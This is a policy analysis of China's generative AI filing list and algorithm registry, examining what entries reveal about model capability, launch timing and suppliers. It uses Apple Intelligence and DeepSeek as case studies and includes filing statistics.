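| Company | Apple Technology Development (Shanghai) Co., Ltd. |
| Territory | Presumably Shanghai, where the company's name places it |
| Filing number | An official identifier with no technical content |
| Filing date | 8 July 2026 |
| Applicable scenario | Apple phones |

The entry confirms that Apple has permission to offer a generative AI service on its phones in China. That news is valuable to Apple's competitors and suppliers, but the entry contains almost no information about the AI. NetEase's *国家网信办发布端侧生成式人工智能服务备案公告* (2026) noted on the day of the notice that Apple had yet to announce the launch date, the first features, or which devices and system versions would support them.

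Even the name "Apple Intelligence" is less informative than it looks, because it is a brand for several features, including rewriting text, summarising, making images and carrying out actions across apps. Apple's original design, presented in June 2024, uses models on the device together with a private cloud service. A reader of the entry can't tell how large the on-device model is or which tasks Apple would send to a server.

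The entry also doesn't show who made the AI, because it lists Apple and has no field for a supplier. 李 cites a report in another Chinese newspaper that Apple will build Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, into Apple Intelligence for users in China, where it will help understand text and images and generate content. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, had already said in February 2025 that Apple had chosen Alibaba as its partner for AI in China. If the report is right, much of what Chinese users see as Apple's AI will depend on Alibaba's models.

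The name also doesn't identify a version. Companies are supposed to report changes to their filed information, but they seem to do so rarely. The CAC's national notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), lists 133 new filings over two months and a change to one existing filing. By the end of October the list had 1,245 filed services, and their developers surely updated more than one of them in those two months. Some may have filed a new version as a new service, but most updates probably don't appear on the list.

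The product itself can sometimes supply information missing from the public entry. Under the same notice, the provider of a live app must state, prominently or on the product's details page, which filed or registered AI service it uses, with the model's name and its filing or launch number. A customer of the travel agency in the earlier example should be able to see which model answers questions in the booking app. The model's identity is often the most useful public information about a registered application, because the application's quality depends largely on the model it uses.

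### Word documents and pictures

The CAC publishes the algorithm registry as a series of Word documents, one for each batch, and Pi and colleagues note that users cannot search or filter them online. To count the algorithms a company has filed, users must download every batch and combine them by hand. The British register lets users search by organisation, function, technical capability, region and date, and sends them email alerts.

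Some notices of generative AI filings are even less convenient because they list services in a picture, which readers can't search for a company's name. Examples are the CAC's table of seven on-device services, which appeared on the social media app WeChat, and 北京日报's *北京市新增22款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), a copy of Beijing's provincial notice of 24 September.

These obstacles matter less than they used to, because current AI models can read a table in a picture and merge hundreds of documents quickly. Company names are a more lasting problem, because entries list the legal entity that filed, which may be a little-known subsidiary. Someone looking for Apple would have to search for 苹果技术开发（上海）有限公司. A large technology group may file through several subsidiaries, so an analyst first needs to know which ones belong to it.

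### What a register of capability would contain

The CAC didn't design the lists to record capability, so better formatting wouldn't make them do so. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose a national register to help governments track the capabilities and risks of frontier models. They argue that governments already require similar registration for medicines, chemicals and nuclear material, but know little about the most powerful AI beyond what developers volunteer.

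The proposed register would require little paperwork. A developer would register a model before deploying it, mostly using information it already has, and would confirm or update the entry twice a year. The developer would not need a licence, and the model would not have to meet a safety standard. The Chinese generative AI filing is almost the reverse, since the company must pass a safety assessment but its public entry contains hardly any technical information.

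The proposal relies heavily on the number of parameters in a model, the amount of computation used to train it, and the amount of training data. McKernon and colleagues would have preferred to test capability directly, but they judged the tests available in 2024 inadequate. They chose these numbers as proxies because larger models trained on more data with more computation tend to be more capable.

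An analyst who knows any two of the three numbers can also estimate the third and roughly compare the model with others. A common rule of thumb for standard language models is that the number of arithmetic operations in training is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations. One with 10 billion parameters and the same data would need a tenth as many. Nothing in an entry on either Chinese list would distinguish these two models.

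The proxies are imperfect because better training methods and cleaner data can make a new model stronger than an older one that used more computation. That is a reason to collect test results as well, and the proposal asks for the method and results of any evaluations or benchmarks the developer has run. It also asks about hardware, the security measures that protect the model, and how the developer monitors the model after release.

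The table compares the proposal with the two Chinese procedures. "Submitted" means that officials receive the information through at least one of them.

| Information | Submitted to Chinese regulators? | Published on either list? | In the proposed register? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | No known requirement | No | Yes |
| Training computation | No known requirement | No | Yes, including later training |
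| Training data | Yes: sources, annotation rules and results of safety checks | No | Yes: amount, type and origin |
| Architecture | Yes | No, apart from the general statement in the algorithm registry | Yes, as a high-level description |
| Benchmark scores for general ability | No common requirement | No | Yes, if the developer has run the tests |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | No common requirement | No | Yes, if the developer has run the tests |
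| Safety measures | Yes: self-assessment, blocked keywords and content moderation | No | Partly: security and monitoring after release |

The first two rows are the least certain. Pi and colleagues write that the generative AI filing captures the "scope, scale, and controllability" of models, which could mean that companies report their parameters. But neither their list of required information nor the Guangzhou guide has a separate item for parameters or computation. A company might include the figures in its description of the architecture, or the filing form might have a field for them, but the public doesn't see them in either case.

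Chinese regulators receive evaluation results, but the state safety standard concentrates on forbidden content and refusals. Sheehan and Du noticed a similar emphasis in 2022 when they compared the registry with model cards, the short documents in which many AI developers describe a model's uses and limits. They found that model cards tend to focus on performance and the registry on security.

Under the proposal, developers would report results only from dangerous-capability tests they have already run and wouldn't have to run new ones. A developer that never checked whether its model could help make a biological weapon would therefore have nothing to report. This follows from the decision to keep the burden low, and it is probably the proposal's weakest point as a safety measure.

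### Collecting information without publishing it

Much of the proposed register would also stay out of public view, so the table doesn't show that China is unusually secretive. McKernon and colleagues intend the register mainly for a government to read, and they want it to be "pragmatically confidential and secure". They warn that an open or poorly protected register could expose trade secrets, help less careful developers copy advanced training methods, and encourage companies to race each other.

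The clearer difference is in which models are listed. McKernon and colleagues would set the registration threshold just above the most capable models of 2024, using measures such as parameters, computation and training data, with separate attention to models for high-risk fields such as biotechnology. A rival could then infer from a bare list of names that each listed model had probably crossed a threshold associated with high capability. A rival can't infer this from the CAC's list, because the public-opinion test has no capability threshold.

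## When an entry appears, compared with the launch

An entry that gives only a name can still help a competitor if it appears before the product launches. A company must complete its generative AI filing before launch, but the rules don't set when the filing becomes public, which can be months before or after the launch.

### From the end of training to the public list

A service goes through seven stages, and outsiders can't date the early ones with any confidence:

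| Stage | Can an outsider date it? |
|---|---|
| The developer finishes training the model | Only if the developer announces it |
| The company submits its documents and test accounts | No, though the filing number may contain a clue |
| The provincial office and the CAC test the service | No |
| The CAC issues a filing number | Only later, if the published entry gives a filing date, as Apple's does |
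| The provincial office announces the filing | Yes |
| The CAC includes the filing in a national notice | Yes |
| The company launches the service | Yes |

The company can launch once it has its number, because the Interim Measures don't require it to wait for the CAC to publish anything. The launch can therefore come before, between or after the two notices.

Suppose a Beijing company finishes training a chatbot on 1 June, tests it internally for a month, and submits its documents on 1 July. The review takes two months, so the company gets its filing number on 1 September and launches a week later. Beijing's cyberspace office announces the filing on 24 September, and the CAC includes it in the national notice of 20 November. (The company is invented, but both offices did publish notices on those days.) An analyst who reads only the national notices finds the chatbot 73 days after its public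 launch and 172 days after training ended. The provincial notice appears sooner, 16 days after the launch.

### How long approval takes

Beijing officials gave the two-month figure used in this example at a press conference in February 2026. According to GMT8 Press, they said the average filing had previously taken four months. Companies in the city had completed 216 filings by then, the most in the country, and the new one-on-one guidance had helped 54 models through the process.

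At the old average, the company in the example would have received its number on 1 November. It would have launched the same model two months later, and its filing would not have appeared in the September–October notice. Faster approval therefore means that models are newer both when they launch and when they appear on the list.

GMT8 Press doesn't explain when the two months begin. If they begin when officials accept a complete set of documents, the figure excludes any earlier consultations and rewriting, and companies wait longer than two months in practice. The average also doesn't show how long the slow cases take, and other offices may be slower than Beijing's, which has had the most practice. Even so, two months is longer than the thirty working days, or about six weeks, that the 2022 provisions allow for accepting a complete algorithm filing.

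Filing numbers may show how long individual companies waited. On 14 October 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which licenses phones for use on Chinese networks, published updated records for Apple's folding phone, the iPhone Duo. The records include filing numbers for three AI services. China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) reproduces these numbers. The one for Apple Intelligence is Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057, and its first eight digits look like the date 16 June 2025.

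That date can't be the approval date, which was 8 July 2026. It may be the day Apple applied, or the day officials opened the file. If so, Apple waited 387 days, more than six times Beijing's average, though a foreign company that relies partly on a Chinese partner's models is not a typical applicant. This reading is a guess, because China Daily doesn't explain the digits. If it is right, anyone could calculate the waiting time for each entry that gives both a number and a filing date.

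### How long publication takes

After approval, a filing isn't published nationally until the CAC's next notice. The notice for September and October came out on 20 November, 80 days after a filing completed on 1 September and 20 days after one completed on 31 October. If companies completed filings at an even rate, the average wait was 50 days.

Most of the delay is because the CAC publishes filings in two-month batches. If it had issued the notice on 1 November, the day after the period ended, the delay for the oldest filings would still have been 61 days.

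The gap between the end of a period and the notice has been shorter than the 20 days in November. The CAC published its total for 31 March 2025 eight days later, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). NetEase quoted the figures for 30 June 2026 on 15 July, so that gap was at most 15 days. Three notices are too few to establish a trend.

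Provincial offices can announce filings before the national batch. 第一财经's *上海市新增2款已备案生成式人工智能服务 Apple智能在列* (2026) lists three new filings that Shanghai announced on 1 June and two more on 15 July. According to related headlines on 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), Shanghai announced another six and Guangdong three on 11 November, nine days before the national notice.

Shanghai's lead over the CAC may be much longer than nine days. If its six companies completed their filings in early November, they were too late for the CAC's September–October notice and will have to wait for the November–December one. If the CAC again publishes 20 days after the period ends, that notice will come out around 20 January 2027, 70 days after Shanghai's. Any September filing in Beijing's notice of 24 September became public 57 days before the CAC published its September–October notice.

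The local office decides application registrations itself, so its notice is the first official announcement. The September–October notice reports 224 new registrations, and Beijing announced 106 of its own at about the same time.

Anyone who wants this head start has to follow the provincial offices one by one, often on WeChat. The notices shorten only the delay after approval, because they don't cover services still under review.

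### Apple Intelligence, from announcement to release

The CAC can also publish a filing outside its normal schedule, as it did for Apple and six other phone services in July 2026. Apple's case is unusually well documented, and most of the information about it came from somewhere other than the list:

| Date | Event | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Apple presents Apple Intelligence | Apple's developer conference |
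| 31 March 2026 | The features briefly appear on iPhones in mainland China | Users noticed them |
| 8 July 2026 | Apple completes its filing for phones | The CAC's notice, a week later |
| 15 July 2026 | The CAC and Shanghai's office publish the filing | The notices themselves |
| 29 September 2026 | The telecoms ministry renews the iPhone Duo's licence | The ministry's records, on 14 October |
| 31 October 2026 | Apple announces its use of Qwen and a December release | Apple |
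| 4 November 2026 | Developers in China get a test version | Apple |
| 9 November 2026 | Shanghai's office adds tablets and laptops to the filing | The office's notice |
| December 2026 | Planned release on iPhones | Apple |

Apple's filing was published seven days after approval. In a normal July–August notice, published 20 days after the end of August, it would have appeared around 20 September, 74 days after approval. Provincial offices usually publish before the CAC, but Shanghai published its notice on the same afternoon.

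The entry appeared about five months before the planned release, which is long notice for consumer software, but Apple had already released the first of the features abroad in October 2024. The first Chinese version includes live translation, writing tools, photo clean-up and notification summaries. It leaves out Siri AI and the other new features that Apple presented in June 2026, according to 凤凰网's *iOS 27.3测试版上线* (2026). When rivals learned in July that Apple was coming to the Chinese market, they could already test most of the features on an iPhone bought abroad.

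The software was also working in China well before the filing was complete. On 31 March some users in mainland China found a new "Apple Intelligence and Siri" option in their settings, which soon disappeared. City News Service's *Apple Says Chinese Mainland iPhone AI Rollout Not Official* (2026) reported that Apple blamed a software glitch. You Yunting, a Shanghai lawyer quoted in The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval*, thought the episode exposed Apple to administrative penalties.

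Outsiders could learn more from that accident than from the entry published in July. People who managed to switch the features on said that their phones downloaded about 9.5 gigabytes of models, and they tried translation, image recognition and photo editing. Wallstreetcn reports these details but wrongly dates the accident to July. Going by the correct date, Apple had a usable product at least 99 days before it completed the filing.

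An even earlier sign came from the ordinary company registry. Deng's *Apple forms Shanghai data-processing venture* reported that Apple had set up Apple Technology Development (Shanghai), with US$35 million of registered capital, for software development, data storage and data processing. This company later made the filing. The registry didn't mention Apple Intelligence, so the connection was easy to see only in hindsight.

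### After the filing, another permit

Apple's wait after July was partly regulatory. ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026) describes the July filing as initial clearance and says Apple needed further approval for a consumer launch. The telecoms ministry then issued network access permits that let Apple add Alibaba's models to the iPhone Duo, the iPhone 18 Pro and earlier phones.

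A chatbot on a website doesn't need a new phone licence, so its developer can launch much sooner after filing. The five months between Apple's entry and its planned release are therefore a poor guide to the gap for other services on the list.

Apple announced on 31 October that it planned the Chinese release for December with iOS 27.3, an update to the iPhone's operating system, according to 金融界's *苹果国行Apple智能开放测试，计划12月随iOS 27.3正式版推出* (2026). As of 8 December the public release had still not happened. Apple distributed a near-final version of the update that morning, and 凤凰网's *苹果iOS 27.3 RC准正式版发布！国行AI即将登场 iPhone Duo新增2D人脸解锁* (2026) reported that the finished version was expected the following week.

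Tablets and laptops are further behind. Shanghai's notice of 9 November cleared both, but Apple hasn't given a launch date for either, as EconoTimes' *Apple Intelligence Gains China Registration for Tablets and Laptops* (2026) notes. Applying the gap for phones to laptops would predict a launch in April 2027, but that prediction would be unreliable because it rests on a single, unfinished case.

### Where the news about Alibaba and Baidu came from

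The CAC's July notice gave neither a launch date nor a supplier. A Reuters report that day, carried in The Standard's *Apple Intelligence AI service registered with China's cyberspace regulator*, cited an unnamed source as saying Apple would use models from both Alibaba and Baidu. Alibaba confirmed its part and said Qwen would work within Apple's systems for phones, tablets, computers and headsets.

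Alibaba's statement pointed to tablets and laptops 117 days before Shanghai's office announced them. The November notice doesn't mention Apple's headset, so including it may require another change to the filing.

The telecoms ministry's October records list Apple Intelligence, Qwen and Tongyi Wanxiang, Alibaba's model for generating images and video. Baidu isn't among the three. The unnamed source may have been wrong about Baidu, or the plan may have changed after July. Or Baidu may supply something the phone's licence doesn't have to list, such as a search service that runs on Baidu's own servers.

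Apple named Alibaba in its announcement at the end of October. Users can have Siri pass some requests to Qwen, ask it about photos and documents, or have it write original text. It is still unclear which model Apple uses for everything else. According to 凤凰网's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案 国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026), Reuters reported in August that Apple had trained a language model for the Chinese market with Alibaba's support. If so, the July entry probably covers this model, and Qwen is a separate service with its own filing. The separate numbers in the ministry's records are consistent with this explanation, but also with an Apple service built largely from someone else's model.

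### Does a new model version need a new filing?

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires providers to report changes to a filing, but it doesn't specify whether a new version of the model counts as a change. The rules for human-like services are clearer, since they require a fresh security assessment when new technology substantially changes the service.

In practice, ordinary updates probably don't change the entry. The number for Qwen in the iPhone Duo's records is ZheJiang-TongYiQianWen-20230901, which appears to date from September 2023. Alibaba has released several generations of Qwen since then. Apple is unlikely to have chosen a three-year-old model for its newest phone, so Alibaba has probably replaced the model and kept the number. Alibaba may have told the CAC privately about each new version, or officials may have tested them, but outsiders can't tell.

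The September–October notice lists only one changed filing, which also suggests that new model versions seldom lead to changed filings. If no services left the list, it had 1,112 entries at the end of August (1,245 minus the 133 new ones). If every service got a new model once a year, about 185 of them would have got one in those two months. If only one in ten did, the number would still be about 19. Either the CAC doesn't count a new version as a change to the filing, or companies seldom report one. Qwen's old number also suggests that developers don't generally file each new version as a separate service.

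Extending a service to more devices does lead to a public change. Shanghai's November notice covered Apple Intelligence for tablets and laptops by adding two "application scenarios" to the existing service rather than listing a new one, and the filing company stayed the same. This could be the single change in the national notice, if officials had completed it by 31 October and Shanghai announced it nine days later. The national notice's text doesn't name the service, so the change could equally be another company's.

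The list is more useful for dating a company's first launch than its later improvements. DeepSeek, for example, was on it by March 2025, so competitors probably have to learn about its newer models from the company or by using them. A recent filing date can also mislead, because a developer may get a new entry for putting a year-old model into a new product under a new name.

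## What an entry reveals about one developer's capability

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company founded in July 2023, was on both Chinese lists before most people outside China had heard of it. Its first entry in the algorithm registry appeared in the June 2024 batch, and in August 2024 it was entry 152 on the generative AI list. In January 2025 it drew worldwide attention when it released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. Readers can use these two entries to test whether the lists give early warning of strong developers.

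### DeepSeek before it was famous

Pi and colleagues write that DeepSeek's first entry appeared "seven months before its public launch", which would make the registry a very good early warning. But by June 2024 the company had already been releasing models for about seven months:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 November 2023 | DeepSeek releases DeepSeek Coder, an open model for programming |
| 29 November 2023 | It releases DeepSeek LLM, a general model with 67 billion parameters, including a chat version |
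| 7 May 2024 | It releases DeepSeek-V2 |
| June 2024 | Its first entry appears in the algorithm registry |
| August 2024 | It appears on the generative AI list |
| 26 December 2024 | It releases DeepSeek-V3 |
| 10 January 2025 | It launches its AI assistant |
| 20 January 2025 | It releases DeepSeek-R1 |

The first three dates come from aifun.cc, a directory of AI tools. That isn't a strong source, but the company's US trademark application, copied in *DEEPSEEK Trademark*, also gives 2 November 2023 as the date of first use. The dates for V3 and R1 are from a Chinese user guide, 至顶科技's *DeepSeek完全实用手册* (2025).

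The mistake probably comes from the assistant. Stoyanovich told a US congressional subcommittee (*Testimony of Dr. Julia Stoyanovich*, 2025) that the assistant launched on 10 January 2025 and quickly rose to the top of Apple's American app store. It was the first DeepSeek product most Americans saw. Attention in China also came late. According to 至顶科技, DeepSeek scored about 60 million on WeChat's index of public interest two days after V3 came out, and 980 million on 31 January.

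### What the entries added

A reader in August 2024 could learn from the names, filing numbers and stated purpose in these entries that DeepSeek existed and had permission to offer generative AI to the public. China Daily named DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot as examples of filed services when it reported on the list the following April, but a reader could not have determined from their two entries which model was better.

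DeepSeek has also published a plain-language explanation of its technology, *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*. It is much longer than a registry entry but reveals little more about performance. DeepSeek writes that its models have parameters "ranging from billions to trillions", which covers everything from a model that fits on a phone to some of the largest in the world. The document gives no test results, but it directs readers to the company's technical reports and publicly downloadable model weights.

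Those were the real evidence of capability. Anyone with enough computing power could have tested the 67-billion-parameter model in November 2023, seven months before the first entry. The technical report for V3, summarised in Exovera's *DEEPSEEK (深度求索)* (2025), then gave the model's size, training data, computing time and test results. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts" model, which means that it uses only some of them, 37 billion, for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the same rule of thumb as before, and counting only the active parameters, an outsider can estimate the computation:

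6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The report also says that training took 2.788 million processor hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in several areas of mathematics and programming, but was slightly weaker in some tests of language understanding and software engineering.

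The August entry gave DeepSeek's name but no indication of how strong its next model would be. Competitors who read the V3 report in December 2024 had good reason to expect a strong one. DeepSeek released R1, built on V3's base model, 25 days after that report.

DeepSeek's papers also have gaps. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scores developers on what they disclose, and it gave DeepSeek a zero on how it acquires training data. CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying it trained V3's base model on "plain web pages and e-books", but this evidently wasn't specific enough to earn credit. The CAC may know more from DeepSeek's algorithm filing.

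### How far an entry should move an estimate

An entry is good evidence of capability only if strong developers are much more likely to file than weak ones. This is unlikely, because the public-opinion test for filing applies to both.

A small example shows the effect. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Take 1,000 AI companies, of which 100 are near the frontier, so that a company picked at random has a 10 per cent chance of being one of them. Let 95 per cent of the leading companies file, and 90 per cent of the others:

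| | Near the frontier | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 95 | 810 | 905 |
| Not on the list | 5 | 90 | 95 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

An analyst now learns that a company is on the list. Of the 905 listed companies, 95 are near the frontier, so the chance that this company is near the frontier is 95 ÷ 905, or about 10.5 per cent. The entry changes the analyst's estimate by half a percentage point.

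In odds terms, the company's chance of being near the frontier is 1 to 9 before the analyst sees the entry. The entry multiplies those odds by the ratio of the two filing rates, 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so it barely changes them. To make the odds even, the analyst would need evidence that is nine times as common among leading companies as among the rest. A good benchmark result might be such evidence. If 90 per cent of the leading companies could reach a certain score and only 10 per cent of the others could, reaching it would raise the estimate from 10 to 50 per cent.

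DeepSeek was on both lists, but this is very weak evidence of its capability. The two entries aren't independent, because both follow from the same decision to offer a service to the public, and even treating them as independent would raise the estimate only to 11 per cent.

The 90 per cent rate for ordinary companies may be too high. In the 36kr estimate that Bit Wise cites, only about 45 per cent of Chinese models had filed by May 2024. If ordinary companies filed at that rate, an entry would raise the estimated chance that a company is near the frontier from 10 to 19 per cent. That may overstate the effect, since the 305 models included 60 from academic institutions. If none of those 60 had filed, the rate for the remaining models is about 56 per cent, and an entry would raise the chance to 16 per cent. These figures count models instead of companies, and they date from a time when many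 developers were still waiting for approval. They suggest that in 2024 an entry was somewhat better evidence than the example implies, but still weak, since even at 19 per cent about four in five listed companies would not be near the frontier.

### Entries that carry more information

A competitor can learn something useful from some entries, usually about what a company is selling. The algorithm registry is better for this than the generative AI list because it names the product. Huajin Securities' *积极布局算法备案，AIGC 落地再提速* (2024), a broker's note for investors, reviews the batch of 487 deep synthesis algorithms that the CAC published on 5 August 2024. Tencent had filed a large-model algorithm for WeChat's search function. The start-up StepFun had one for generating several types of content, used in its Yuewen chatbot. ByteDance's Douyin had separate models for education and medicine.

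Baidu, which makes much of its money from search, would want to know that Tencent had filed a generative model for searching WeChat. It would still have to try the product to learn whether the answers were good. The product may also have been public already, because developers file algorithms after launch.

An entry for a technical supporter, which sells AI to other businesses, may reveal more about a company's engineering than an entry for a consumer app. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, an analysis of both lists as of April 2025, argues that serious developers usually let other companies build on their models, while a company with only a consumer app has often built it on someone else's model. By Trivium's rough count, 650 of the 2,000 companies with public generative AI had a technical supporter entry.

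If 200 of the 2,000 companies were near the frontier and 95 per cent of those had a business entry, they would account for 190 of the 650. A business entry would then raise the estimated chance that a company is near the frontier from 10 to 29 per cent, compared with a rise of half a percentage point for an ordinary entry in the earlier example. But whether a company has a business entry depends on the kind of business it runs as well as its skill. Canva, an Australian design company, has one for a tool that generates images.

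Names are less reliable evidence of capability. Trivium China found 971 entries with "large model" in the name and suspected that most were lightly modified copies of models such as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama. An entry from a large company doesn't prove the company's own ability in AI either. The state oil company PetroChina has an entry for Kunlun, a 70-billion-parameter model for geological research and office work. According to state media, China Mobile, Huawei and iFlytek helped to develop it.

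DeepSeek's first entry was a different kind of signal, a first filing by a little-known firm, but such filings are very common. Pi and colleagues found that 76 per cent of the 3,787 entities in the algorithm registry, or nearly 2,900, had filed only one algorithm. Most of these are probably small companies with one modest product, and nothing in a registry entry distinguishes them from a firm that will go on to match DeepSeek's success.

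A developer's first filing is more useful as a reason to look further than as a measure of capability. An analyst who searched for DeepSeek in June 2024 would have quickly found its open models. Company records would have been more confusing. Exovera found that the main DeepSeek company had registered capital of only 10 million yuan and four people enrolled in social insurance, although it reportedly had 139 research and development staff. Ownership records were more helpful because they led to the founder, Liang Wenfeng, who also controlled the hedge fund group High-Flyer, which had built a large computing platform for AI research, Fire-Flyer II. Access to that much computing power is a much better sign of capability than a place on the list, though Exovera warns that the links between these companies are complex and hard to trace.

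### Counting a company's entries

Perhaps a company with many entries is stronger than a company with one. The two main counts don't support this, and they don't even agree on which company has the most:

| Company | Pi and colleagues, November 2025 | Trivium China, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (with Ant) | Outside the top five | 66 |
| Tencent | 33 | 52 |
| NetEase | Outside the top five | 37 |
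| Baidu | 19 | 24 |
| ByteDance | 23 | 20 |
| SenseTime | 16 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 3 |

Pi and colleagues counted entries of all types in the algorithm registry, apparently by the name of the company that filed. Trivium counted generative AI entries on both lists and combined the entries of each group's subsidiaries. Alibaba files through many subsidiaries, so it ranks first in Trivium's count but isn't among the five largest filers in Pi and colleagues' count. DeepSeek's third entry in Trivium's count is probably the one on the generative AI list.

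Neither ranking resembles a ranking of capability. DeepSeek is at the bottom of both, with a sixteenth of Tencent's total in the count by Pi and colleagues. In Trivium China's longer table, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, also has three entries, and MiniMax has five. Trivium considers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax highly innovative. NetEase has 37 entries, but Trivium knows of nothing particularly revolutionary in its AI work. A low count isn't a sign of quality either, since Zhipu AI, another leading start-up, has 14.

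The number of entries a company has mostly reflects how many apps and subsidiaries it has. Alibaba's entries include a customer service chatbot for its shopping site Tmall, a tool that writes minutes of video meetings, a helper for restaurants on its food delivery app and an algorithm that makes videos of people dancing. All four could run on one excellent model or on four mediocre ones. DeepSeek has a single main chatbot, and no improvement to the model behind it adds to the count.

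Subsidies also affect the number of filings. Pi and colleagues note that Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm. *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's analysis of more than 6,000 records for ChinaTalk, reports that Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward for filing a model from 2 million yuan in 2023 to 5 million in 2025. Dozens of other cities pay between 500,000 and 5 million yuan per filing. These payments may make it worthwhile for a company to file a minor product that it would otherwise have dropped or merged into another. They also give weak developers a reason to file, which makes a single entry even less informative.

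### When a strong developer is missing

In the illustrative example, 95 companies are not on the list and five of them are near the frontier. Absence therefore lowers the estimated chance that a company is near the frontier from 10 to about 5 per cent, a bigger change than an entry produces. The estimate falls only because the example assumes that leading companies are less likely than others to stay off the list. If 20 per cent of them stayed off, compared with 10 per cent of the others, the absent companies would include 20 leading ones and 90 others, and absence would raise the estimate to 18 per cent.

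A leading developer may keep its best model for its own staff, for example to write code or train the next model. The Interim Measures exempt such use. A purely internal deployment needs neither a filing nor a registration, as Li and Xu confirm in *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, a 2025 guide for users of DeepSeek and similar models. This is the most serious gap for a competitor, because an internal model may also have no paper, no public test results and no customers who could describe it.

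A model sold only to businesses may be missing from the records. Qian explains that they exclude specialised services built for a single client and non-public research such as military work. An analyst should check the technical supporters in the algorithm registry before concluding that a company is absent.

Bit Wise suggested in 2024 that some developers might launch overseas while they waited for approval at home. A competitor outside China could then use the product before it appeared on any Chinese list.

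Outsiders can assess a developer's capability most easily when it releases open weights. DeepSeek released three open-weight models before its first registry entry. An analyst who took its absence from the registry in early 2024 as a sign of weakness would have been wrong, and could easily have avoided the mistake by testing the models.

Finally, a company may have applied and not yet passed. The government publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot distinguish a service that officials keep sending back for changes from one that its developer never submitted. Even if an analyst learned of the delay, it would more likely reflect trouble with forbidden content or excessive refusals than poor mathematics or programming.

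### Recent models without entries of their own

A competitor can't learn from the lists when most of the newest models were filed, because Qian found that they record families of models rather than versions. DeepSeek's entries date from 2024. In 2025 DeepSeek released R1, V3.1 and V3.2, Alibaba released several Qwen3 models, and Moonshot released Kimi K2, but none of these has its own entry. The list has only DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, each added when the family was first filed. According to Qian, a few developers filed updates between 2022 and 2023, but this was never common.

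The gap between a model family's listing and a later release doesn't reliably show how much warning the filing gave. DeepSeek appeared on the generative AI list in August 2024, about five months before R1 came out, but officials almost certainly hadn't seen R1 when they approved the filing. Qian estimates that reviewing a newly developed model takes two to five months and notes that the company has to finish the model before submitting it. DeepSeek therefore probably submitted its model by June at the latest, and it didn't release V3, the model R1 is built on, until December. Officials most likely tested V2 or something older.

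The error is larger for Qwen, whose filing number seems to date from September 2023, more than a year before any Qwen3 model came out. The gap between filing and release would grow with each new version, but it would measure only the age of the original filing.

The comparison makes sense only for a developer's first product, and even then the list tends to be late. Qian estimates that dates in the records are usually about three months behind a model's actual development or deployment. DeepSeek's first registry entry appeared about seven months after DeepSeek Coder. But that was only about a month after V2, so a reader who found the company through the registry that June could have downloaded a nearly new model.

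## What the whole list reveals about the industry

A single entry barely changes an estimate of one company's ability, but an analyst who compiles thousands of them can see how fast companies are filing, where they are based and how much they rely on each other's models. Pi and colleagues argue that registers are useful for this kind of aggregate analysis even when each record is vague or nearly empty.

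### From 64 filings to 1,245

Companies had completed 64 generative AI filings by December 2023, 188 by August 2024 and 302 by December 2024, according to a CAC report cited in Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025). They completed another 446 in 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC's notices for 2026 each cover two months.

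| Date | Completed filings | New since the previous row | Application registrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – | – |
| August 2024 | 188 | 124 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 114 | 105 |
| 1 November 2025 | 611 | 309 | 306 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 137 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 48 | 481 |
| April 2026 | 868 | 72 | 530 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 120 | 598 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 124 | 731 |
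| October 2026 | 1,245 | 133 | 955 |

The November 2025 row comes from GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office* (2025), and the February 2026 row from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). The April totals are sums, because Digital Policy Alert gives only the new filings and registrations for that period. They agree with the June totals in 第一财经's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

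The figures in the 2026 notices add up exactly (748 + 48 + 72 + 120 + 124 + 133 = 1,245), as do those from earlier years. The CAC therefore doesn't seem to have subtracted any services from its total in almost three years, although some of the early chatbots have surely closed. The total is better understood as the number of approvals ever granted than as the number of services people can use today.

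Companies completed an average of about 20 filings a month in 2024, 37 a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. But the pace varies so much over short periods that a count for one or two months can mislead. Companies completed 137 filings in the last two months of 2025 and only 48 in the next two, which included the Spring Festival holiday.

Qian finds a more meaningful pattern in 2025, when products that used existing models surged about three months after DeepSeek released R1 in January, and newly developed models surged about six months after. The delays make sense because a company that only wanted to put R1 in its app could apply almost at once, while a competitor building its own model had to finish it first and then wait through a longer review.

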